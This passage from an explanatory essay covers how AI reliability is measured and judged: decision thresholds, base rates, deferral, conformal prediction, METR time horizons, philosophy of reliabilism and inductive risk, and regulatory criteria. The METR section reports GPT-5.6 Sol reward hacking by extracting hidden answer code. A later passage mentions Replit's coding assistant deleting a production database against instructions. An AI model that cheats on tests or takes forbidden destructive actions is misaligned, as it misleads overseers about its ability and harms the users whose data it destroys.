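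With a low threshold, the program will often be wrong when the company acts on it. In streets with a 12% chance of a leak, crews will find a sound pipe in 88 of every 100 digs. Residents who watch them find nothing may call the program unreliable, but the company is still right to dig because a stricter threshold would cost it more.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If only 4% of the streets to which the program assigns a 12% probability have a leak, each dig there has an expected loss of £960, compared with £360 for leaving the pipe alone. A company with good records can avoid this problem by testing many cut-offs on past cases and keeping the one that would have cost the least, which works even if the probabilities are miscalibrated.

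### What an alarm is worth

Many systems give only an alarm or no alarm, so the user has to work out the probability behind it. Take a screening program for a disease that affects 1% of people. It has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of those who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of those who are healthy. Among 10,000 people the results are:

| | Ill | Healthy |
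|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 90 | 990 |
| **No alarm** | 10 | 8,910 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms are true, or about 8%. If a missed case is again nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 10%, so an alarm isn't enough to justify treatment. If each false alarm costs 1, treating everyone with an alarm costs 990 + 10 × 9 = 1,080, while treating nobody costs 100 × 9 = 900.

In a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, the same program raises 450 true alarms and 950 false ones per 10,000 people, so about 32% of alarms are now correct. Treating everyone with an alarm costs 1,400, compared with 4,500 for treating nobody. The program's error rates are identical in both places, but its alarms are worth acting on only where the base rate is above about 1.2%.

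For the general population, a second test can make the program worthwhile. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, 81 ill people and 99 healthy ones will test positive twice, so 45% of those who do are ill. If only they are treated, the 99 unnecessary treatments and 19 missed cases cost 99 + 19 × 9 = 270, plus the cost of 1,080 second tests. Running the same program again on the same scan would not help, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

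### Leaving a case to a person

A second test is worth running only when the first leaves enough doubt. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. If all errors are equally bad, and leaving a case to a person is a fraction d as bad as an error, the machine should give its best answer when its confidence is above 1 − d and defer otherwise.

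With unequal costs the rule has two thresholds. Suppose the water company can pay £500 to send an engineer with a listening device, who always finds out whether the pipe is leaking. Digging straight away is cheaper than sending her if (1 − p) × £1,000 is less than £500, which means p is above 50%. Ignoring the pipe is cheaper if p × £9,000 is less than £500, which means p is below about 5.6%. The company should send her when p is between these thresholds. If a visit cost more than £900, the company would never send her, because the expected loss from deciding without her is highest at p = 10%, where it is £900.

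Engineers make mistakes too. If an engineer's mistakes add an average of £150 to the cost of each visit, the company should send her only when p is between 7.2% and 35%. It has to estimate the £150 average from the doubtful streets, because a person who is excellent on ordinary cases may do much worse on the ones that are hard for a machine.

Deferring more cases lowers the error rate on the rest. Suppose the voters' helpline gets 1,000 questions and its chatbot is perfectly calibrated. The chatbot assigns 99% confidence to 500 of its answers, 90% to 300 and 60% to 200.

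| Chatbot answers when its confidence is | Wrong answers | Error rate | Questions left to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 115 | 11.5% | **0** |
| 90% or more | 35 | 4.4% | 200 |
| 99% or more | **5** | **1.0%** | 500 |

A helpline with two employees may have to accept the first row. If the chatbot gave every answer 88.5% confidence, it could be just as well calibrated overall, but the managers could only accept all its answers or none. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score agents on both calibration and how well their confidence separates successes from failures.

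### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others began developing in the 1990s, lets a system give a set of possible answers when it is unsure of a single answer. The user chooses how often the set must contain the truth, such as 90% of the time.

Suppose a program grades eye photographs on a five-step scale. The developer takes 99 photographs with known grades that the program was not trained on. For each, he records 1 minus the probability the program gave the right grade, so a higher score means a worse prediction. He sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If this is 0.85, then for each new photograph the program lists every grade it gives a probability of at least 0.15.

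If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The set contains the right grade in at least 90 of these places, which guarantees a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee holds even if the program's probabilities are uncalibrated or make no sense, but a poor program will produce large sets that don't help a doctor much.

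The 90% is an average over cases, so no single patient can rely on it. If nine in ten patients have clear photographs, and their sets contain the right grade 95% of the time, the average is 90% even if sets for the remaining patients, perhaps those with cataracts, contain it only 45% of the time. A hospital can fix this for groups it knows about by repeating the procedure within each one, provided it has enough graded photographs from each. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual unless it gives uselessly large sets.

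The guarantee doesn't cover a natural use of the sets, which is to accept a grade when it is the only one listed and send the other cases to a specialist. Out of 1,000 sets, 600 might contain one grade and 400 several. If the larger sets all include the right grade, all 100 permitted errors fall among the 600 that nobody checks, for an error rate of 17%. The hospital has to measure the error rate of the accepted cases directly.

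### How much evidence a whole system needs

The first section described a company that would install a spam filter only if it sent fewer than one in a thousand genuine messages to the spam folder. Suppose the filter makes no such mistake in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^n. That probability falls to 5% when n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The company therefore needs 3,000 genuine messages in a row without a mistake.

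| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 messages | 3,000 messages |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophe per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the driving figure in 2016. The table uses the death rate of human drivers in the United States, so 275 million miles without a death would show only that driverless cars kill people at no higher a rate than human drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

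Counting more frequent failures shortens the test. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. But a car that causes fewer injuries doesn't necessarily cause fewer deaths. For example, it might brake well in town traffic but fail to recognise an overturned lorry on a motorway.

Rabanser and colleagues report the aviation figure as the US Federal Aviation Administration's target. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would take over 340 years to complete the test, so engineers have to show by calculation that a design meets the target. If each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testing each computer's failure rate takes only 300,000 failure-free hours, which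 a hundred units can complete in about four months.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same language model strongly tended to fail together. Multiplying two such agents' failure rates therefore doesn't give the probability that both fail. A company that has one agent check another's work needs to measure how often both are wrong on the same case.

The trials also need to be independent. Three thousand messages from the same ten senders provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, and Pan and colleagues point out that failures in field records often depend on one another. They add that most records of AI failures omit exposure, meaning the miles, hours of work or tool calls during which the failures happened. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions. Calculating a failure rate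 from such an incident requires knowing how many tasks the assistant completed safely. Pan and colleagues want public registries to provide those totals.

A test that allows no mistakes also rejects good systems. A filter that loses one genuine message in 2,000 is twice as good as the company requires, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a 3,000-message test. To have an 80% chance, a filter would have to lose no more than one in about 13,000. A longer test that allows a few mistakes would pass more of the good filters, but the company would have to pay for the additional labelled mail.

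### How long a task an agent can take on

Most users of agents that write software would accept a far lower success rate than airline passengers would from a flight, and the rate they require determines which jobs they can hand over. METR's time horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers estimate how long each task in a suite takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. They then run the agent six times on each task and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%.

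When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and in March it corrected an error in the curve fitting. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary site, lists values that it took from METR's data file in October 2026:

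| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | **17.4 hours** | **3.1 hours** |

Someone who accepts a 50% chance of success can give Claude Opus 4.5 a task of almost five hours (its 50% horizon), but if they need an 80% chance, the limit falls to one sixth of that. The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the uncertainty ranges for the 80% figures overlap almost entirely (27 to 170 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 52 to 159 minutes for Gemini).

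The right threshold depends on whether anyone checks the work. Suppose a task takes a programmer five hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes her half an hour. If the agent succeeds half the time and she does the failed tasks herself, she spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 hours per task. She would save time at any success rate above 10%. If a firm instead uses the same agent's work unchecked, and each failure takes 50 hours to repair, it loses an average of 25 hours per task. The firm would save time only if the agent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

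METR doesn't publish horizons for very high success rates. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 17 minutes at 90% and less than a minute at 99%, but there is good reason to distrust these numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A model that completes 85% of half-hour tasks may therefore complete only slightly more of the two-minute ones, so raising the required success rate from 85% to 87% could cut the model's time horizon from half an hour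 to nearly two minutes.

Errors in the human times affect every horizon. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or longer, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so METR's data are better evidence of the pace of progress than of the longest task a given agent can handle.

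### What to do with a cheating agent

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more reward hacking, which METR calls cheating, than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended mainly on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
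|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That suits an employer, who needs a working program and has no hidden answer for the agent to copy. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

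### Thresholds on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Of these three types of work, a manager who required a 50% success rate would delegate only the monitoring, and would delegate none of them if the requirement were 80%.

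Several older models had already passed a 50% success rate on tasks longer than four hours in METR's suite. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do at work. He writes that the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

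His objection holds against people who use the chart to predict the automation of whole jobs, a use METR itself warns against. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, unlike much real work. METR's hours may also not be comparable to OpenAI's. METR times people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would finish many of the same tasks much faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a task it puts at two hours could be far longer on METR's scale.

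Employers can also set the threshold at the standard they apply to people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met its standard for an employee. The two models named in the title ranked highest on Epoch's index of capabilities.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing a 50% or an 80% threshold would not change that result, but other researchers might have found some of the designs good enough to use.

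## Whether reliability is a fact about a system or a choice by its judges

A more lenient panel might have accepted test designs that METR's staff rejected. Two debates in philosophy bear on whether it follows that a system is only as reliable as its judges decide. One is about when a source is reliable enough to believe, and the other is about whether anyone can call evidence "strong enough" without considering the harm a mistake would do.

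### Believing a system nobody can follow

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. People were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood the retina. The theory is attractive for AI because nobody can follow all the calculations behind a neural network's output.

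Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops a version called computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and that a reliable algorithm tends to produce true outputs most of the time. Evidence of this tendency comes from "reliability indicators", which he sorts into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the ways a research community comes to accept it. He compares this to how scientists trust a microscope because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and colleagues can accept or reject the users' reports.

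Durán's main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Durán treats its AUC of 0.954 as meaning that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, although AUC and accuracy are different measures. He denies that this result justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal, because a high score doesn't provide a scientific basis for inferring criminality from a face.

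This seems right, but it seems to conflict with his definition, under which a program is reliable if 95% of its outputs are true. The labels can explain the apparent conflict, because they recorded whether someone was wanted or convicted, which also depends on whom the police pursue and the courts convict. The network's rate of agreement with those labels therefore isn't the share of its outputs that are true.

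Grote and colleagues list four safeguards from earlier versions of the theory: formal checks and benchmarks, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful use, and the trust of experts. They describe these as a collection of good practices that no single theory implies. The last two work only in a field with settled standards for using the model. Experts' trust can't establish a model's reliability if the experts haven't agreed on when to trust it. New models often unsettle these standards. For example, people still disagree about how much a judge should rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk.

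### One answer, many success rates

Reliabilism also faces an older difficulty, the generality problem. Suppose a model answers 10,000 medical questions and gets 95% right overall, but only 60% of the 1,000 about rare diseases. For 200 of the rare-disease questions, the prompt included a textbook page. A doctor now asks about a rare disease, pastes in such a page and gets a correct answer. How reliable was the process that produced it?

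| Description of the process | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| This model | 9,500 of 10,000 | 95% |
| This model on rare diseases | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| This model on rare diseases, with a textbook page | 170 of 200 | 85% |
| This model on this question, this once | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All four descriptions are true of the doctor's answer. If a justified belief needs a success rate of at least 90%, her belief is justified under the descriptions in the first and last rows but not under the other two. The last description is useless because it makes every true belief justified and every false one unjustified.

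Buijsman (2023) reviews several ways of picking the right description in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* Some philosophers define the process by the believer's evidence or mental steps. Someone who sees only a model's outputs has the same kind of evidence and goes through the same steps every time, so this definition leads back to the first row. Others propose dividing the process by every factor that affects its success rate. Critics reply that the division would go on until each type contained only true beliefs or only false ones, as in the last row.

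Buijsman keeps the broad description, "believing this model", but measures its success over a narrower range of inputs. He can't use all possible inputs, because almost every system fails on most of them. One vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses, and classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. He can't simply use normal inputs either, because a system's accuracy can vary widely among them. A program that classified faces by gender was right about 99% of the time for white men but 65.3% of the time for the group it did worst on, and all of these people had normal faces.

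His range therefore consists of beliefs with similar content, formed from inputs similar to the actual one. The program is judged on faces like the one it was given, so it is reliable for a white man's face but not for an African-American woman's. In the medical example, the rule points towards the third row, which seems the most sensible choice for the doctor.

The rule about content works less well. Buijsman counts both the cases in which a system gives a particular answer and those in which it should have. Suppose a program labels 50 photographs "hammer", 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 photographs of hammers. It is right in 40 of these 90 cases, or 44%. But someone who believes the program whenever it outputs "hammer" will be right 80% of the time. The 44% matters more to someone who has to find every hammer.

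Buijsman also doesn't settle how similar the inputs must be, saying only that the range should be "reasonably large, but not too large". He adds that success within the range must not be accidental, but leaves "accidental" to be defined in later work. The condition is meant to exclude cases like a traveller who takes every yellow building for a barn, in a district where most apparent barns are painted fronts but the yellow ones happen to be real.

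The range has to depend partly on what someone wants to know and already knows, but some ranges are still better than others. A doctor who relies on the 95% figure when she asks 1,000 questions about rare diseases will expect 50 wrong answers and get about 400.

### How strong is strong enough?

Even when everyone agrees on the range, someone has to decide when there is enough evidence that a system is reliable over it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no such decision can be free of values:

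1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

We would demand much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

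Conventional statistics still require someone to choose a confidence level. The company's spam filter had to handle 3,000 messages without a mistake to give 95% confidence, and it would have to handle about 4,600 for 99%. The choice depends on how much harm a mistaken approval would do.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of such mistakes "inductive risk". He agreed that values help set the rule for accepting a hypothesis but denied that they can count as evidence for it. For example, the danger of poisoning patients may justify requiring stronger evidence that a drug is pure, but it isn't evidence of the drug's purity.

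In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's first premise. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child, so a scientist can't serve both by either accepting or rejecting the hypothesis. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let each of them decide.

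Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He conceded that his view had serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't resemble actual science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but that his conclusion still holds for scientists who advise governments because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

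Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds inductive risk long before anyone accepts a hypothesis, so her argument doesn't need the first premise. In her main example, researchers give laboratory animals dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and compare their cancer rate with that of other animals. They must choose how large a difference counts as an effect. With a stricter standard, they will miss more real dangers but raise fewer false alarms. They also take risks when they choose a method and when they describe and interpret the data. A regulator who receives only the final result can't weigh these risks, so Douglas concludes that the scientists must.

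### Does a calibrated model prove Jeffrey right?

Machine learning developers take such risks when they set a loss function. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, studies programs that sort cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. Many functions fit the same data, and the weight a developer gives each kind of error affects which one training selects. The data can't determine whether a missed cancer should count five or fifty times as much as a false alarm. Karaca concludes that developers need social values to build the model, and that whoever decides whether to use it needs values too.

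In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) accepts part of this. He thinks some arguments move too quickly from the range of possible models to social values, because designers also have reasons that concern only how well an algorithm learns. But he agrees that putting those reasons into practice brings in other values too.

A developer could avoid Karaca's problem by following Jeffrey's recommendation. If she trains the model with log loss, it learns to output probabilities without her having to specify how bad each kind of mistake is. Each user can then set their own threshold, as the water company did. A doctor and a vet could use the same calibrated model and act differently on the same output, so Jeffrey's division of labour is possible at the last step.

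The earlier steps are harder to separate from values. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 similar patients are ill, but the specialists who labelled the training data missed one case in ten and recorded only 99. A model perfectly calibrated to these labels gives each patient a 9.9% chance of being ill. A doctor who treats patients whose predicted risk is above 10% will treat none of them, although their real risk is 11%. Better labels would have taken more of the specialists' time, and whether that time was worth spending depends on the harm of leaving ill people untreated.

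Calibration doesn't determine which probability to report, either. Suppose a third of a group smokes, and 40% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers have a disease, so 20% of the whole group has it. A model that ignores smoking gives a smoker a 20% chance of having the disease, while one that includes it gives her 40%, and both models can be perfectly calibrated. This is the generality problem again, because she belongs to both the whole group and the group of smokers. The second model has a better expected score under any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a good reason to prefer it. But someone still has to decide whether the improvement justifies asking patients if they smoke.

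Jeffrey could reply that the developer should also report the labels' error rate, so that users can correct for it. This works if someone has measured that rate. Users may not even need the correction, since the difference between 9.9% and 11% matters only to a user whose threshold lies between them. Karaca describes a similar dispute about climate models, in which Winsberg argued that estimates of uncertainty depend on social values and Parker replied that Winsberg had exaggerated their influence. The size of that influence has to be checked case by case.

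A system that acts must do more than report a probability. An agent that clears shared storage must either delete a file or leave it. Unless it asks a person first, its developers have already set, through training or instructions, how sure it must be that nobody needs the file.

### Right for the wrong reason

Some philosophers accept that a system can be reliable but deny that reliability is enough for knowledge. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a program that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, which also differed in how much space they showed above the patients' shoulders. The program learned to use this difference to classify the images. Even if it were usually right in practice, Vandenburgh argues, a doctor who believed it wouldn't know that her patient was ill, just as someone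 who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, even if it happens to be 8:14.

Vandenburgh uses a condition called safety to explain what is missing. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, meaning it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. If the hospital had positioned its patients differently, the doctor could easily have believed the same diagnosis when it was false. Vandenburgh holds that users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

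A reliabilist can answer that the X-ray program is unreliable over a wider range of patients and hospitals. That explains much of the example, but the reason for a program's success still matters, because a hospital that knows its program uses the space above the shoulders can expect trouble from a change of equipment before any errors appear in its records.

Vandenburgh's requirement is too strict as a general rule for action. The water company is right to dig when there is a 12% chance of a leak, even though it doesn't know there is one. The requirement is more convincing for punishment. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, a court shouldn't hold it liable for a crash on that evidence alone, even though the verdict would probably be correct.

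Smart and colleagues make the moral side of this objection in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They argue that people tend to adopt reliabilism about machine learning without noticing, and that it doesn't provide the moral justification that high-stakes uses also need. They want human processes to form a moral "wrapper" around the outputs. For example, a benefits office whose program is right about 99% of refusals still wrongly refuses 100 of every 10,000 people it turns down. Those people need a way to learn the reason and to appeal, which the program's accuracy doesn't provide. Even if the face classifier's outputs were right 95% of the time, it would be wrong to jail someone because of the shape of their mouth.

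These objections limit what we can conclude from reliability. They don't show that reliability itself is a choice, since a court can accept that the 80% figure is correct and still reject the evidence about the buses.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that reliability is a choice by a system's judges has a weak and a strong form. The weak thesis is that people choose the criteria for reliability, but how a system performs under those criteria is a fact. The strong thesis is that calling a system reliable only means that its judges have accepted it, and that they can't be mistaken about whether it is reliable.

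The generality problem supports the weak thesis, because someone has to choose a row of the table but can't choose the number in it. It would support the strong thesis only if every row served every purpose equally well, and the doctor's 400 wrong answers are reason to think the rows don't.

Rudner's argument also supports only the weak thesis. His fourth premise is about the harm of a mistake, and accepting a toxic drug as safe can be a mistake only if the drug's toxicity doesn't depend on who accepts it. Douglas and Karaca find value judgements at more stages, but this only adds more choices. Like Hempel, Douglas holds that values help determine how much risk of error to accept but are not evidence that a claim is true.

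A system's failure rate is separate from the process of finding it out. A defender of the strong thesis could confuse the two by combining Rudner's reply to Jeffrey with the problem of labels, and argue that the failure rate is just one more thing people have accepted because measuring it requires someone to accept a set of labels, a sample and a level of confidence. A company that tests its spam filter on 300 messages instead of 3,000 is more likely to install a bad one, but the test has no effect on how many invoices that filter will lose.

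The strong thesis is more plausible where approval defines success, as it may for a tactful email. But if a developer predicts that 90% of readers will approve of a system's emails and only 60% do, the developer was still wrong. The thesis is true only of judges who state no criterion and decide each case as they like. These judges can't be wrong, but nobody learns anything about the system from their verdicts.

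Most real criteria are somewhere in between, definite for some outputs and vague for others. Suppose a company asks for "appropriate" replies to customers, and of 100 replies, 80 are clearly appropriate, 5 are clearly not, and 15 are borderline. The system's success rate on these replies is then between 80% and 95%, and rereading them won't narrow the range. Until someone decides which borderline replies count as appropriate, a claim that 90% of the replies met the standard is neither true nor false.

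## How reliability criteria admit or exclude applications

Regulators, judges and companies often have to approve or refuse a system before every borderline case is settled. A medical regulator can decide using two percentages if a program answers a single question. European product law, American courts and OpenAI's release decisions use broader terms such as "appropriate", "reliable" and "within scope", which someone has to interpret for each system.

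### Eye screening without a doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous AI diagnostic system, IDx-DR. The program checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy without needing a doctor to interpret them. It reports whether a patient has more than mild disease, so an ordinary clinic can decide whom to send to a specialist.

The evidence came from a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. As *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes, the researchers fixed their targets in advance:

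| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of ill people flagged) | over 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of healthy people cleared) | over 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

Both results beat their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends well below 85%. If the researchers had applied the targets to the bottom of each interval, the program would have passed on specificity and failed on sensitivity. Only 198 participants had more than mild disease. With the same measured sensitivity, the researchers would have needed about 900 such people, and so roughly 3,700 participants in total, to bring the bottom of the interval above 85%.

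The reference standard was stricter than an ordinary eye examination. Certified photographers took wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* cites a 2016 study in which a Google program had sensitivity above 96% and specificity above 93%. A buyer can't conclude that Google's program was better, because the two studies used different patients and standards, and the grading method alone can change a program's score.

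The trial admitted only people with no history of retinopathy, so its results don't support using the program to monitor patients already diagnosed with it, though these patients need regular checks more than most. The criterion also covers only one disease. A patient with glaucoma but no retinopathy could get a correct negative result and wrongly assume that her eyes are healthy.

The sensitivity and specificity also exclude patients whose photographs the program can't read, who made up 3.9% of participants in the 2018 trial. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the program with an ophthalmologist's examination, and found that every sensitivity and specificity fell once the researchers counted patients with missing or unreadable images. If 3.9% of the ill people in the 2018 trial had also had unreadable photographs, and each counted as a miss, a sensitivity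 of 87.2% would drop to about 84%, just below the target. A clinic that sends all such patients to a specialist doesn't miss them, but for those patients it loses the saving that it bought the program for.

The authorisation also made it easier for similar products to follow, and the FDA has since cleared a rival program, EyeArt. Under US law, the maker of a later device can often get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A developer with a new kind of product can't use this route because there is no such device to compare it with.

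### Language models in the clinic

This kind of criterion is much harder to write for a language model that answers doctors' questions. IDx-DR has one kind of input and very few possible outputs. A doctor may ask a chatbot about a rash, a drug dose or the wording of a letter, and sensitivity can only be measured for a specified condition. Testing a chatbot on 200 diseases, with as many ill patients for each as the eye trial had, would require 39,600 confirmed cases. The results still wouldn't cover drug doses or letters, and the developer might have to repeat the tests after changing the model.

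A narrower use makes the problem manageable. If a hospital uses the same model only to report whether a discharge letter mentions a penicillin allergy, its staff can read a few thousand letters and calculate how often the model misses a mention and how often it reports one that isn't there.

Some software for doctors needs no such test, because in 2016 Congress removed certain programs that support clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals and lets them review the reasons, so that they don't rely mainly on its output. It doesn't cover programs that analyse medical images, such as IDx-DR, or programs that advise patients directly. A language model that finds and summarises treatment guidelines for a doctor may qualify, depending on what its developer claims for it. The model may still be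 wrong more often than IDx-DR, which had to pass a trial because no doctor reviews its results.

### Accuracy in European product law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The Act contains no equivalent of the 85% target. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Systems that keep learning after release must also be designed to limit the risk that their biased outputs will influence later ones.

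The provider, usually the company that develops the system, chooses the metric and must declare it in the instructions for use, together with the level of accuracy. Under Article 9, the provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This resembles the eye trial, except that the provider can set its own target and, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, also assess whether it has met the requirements.

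Software that detects cheating in exams is on the list. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and a program flags 18 of them along with 49 honest students. Its provider could truthfully declare that the program is 95% accurate or that it catches 90% of cheats, but a school needs to know that 73% of the flagged students are honest.

Technical standards could limit this freedom by specifying which metrics suit which systems. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the duties it covers. They missed their April 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The EU has since moved those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses, which include education and recruitment, so Article 15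 doesn't keep any exam software off the market until then.

A provider can sometimes avoid the duties by limiting what its system does. A system on the list doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk and only performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications, or prepares material for a person to assess. This exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. The exception makes sense when the remaining task is harmless, but a "preparatory" summary may determine the decision if an official with 80 files to review reads nothing else.

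### Invented citations

US courts impose no accuracy requirement on the tools that lawyers use to write their arguments. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Lawyers may therefore use a very unreliable chatbot if they check everything it writes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

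The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. Its entries show that the problem recurs, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate. The database omits inventions that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have written with AI and checked properly.

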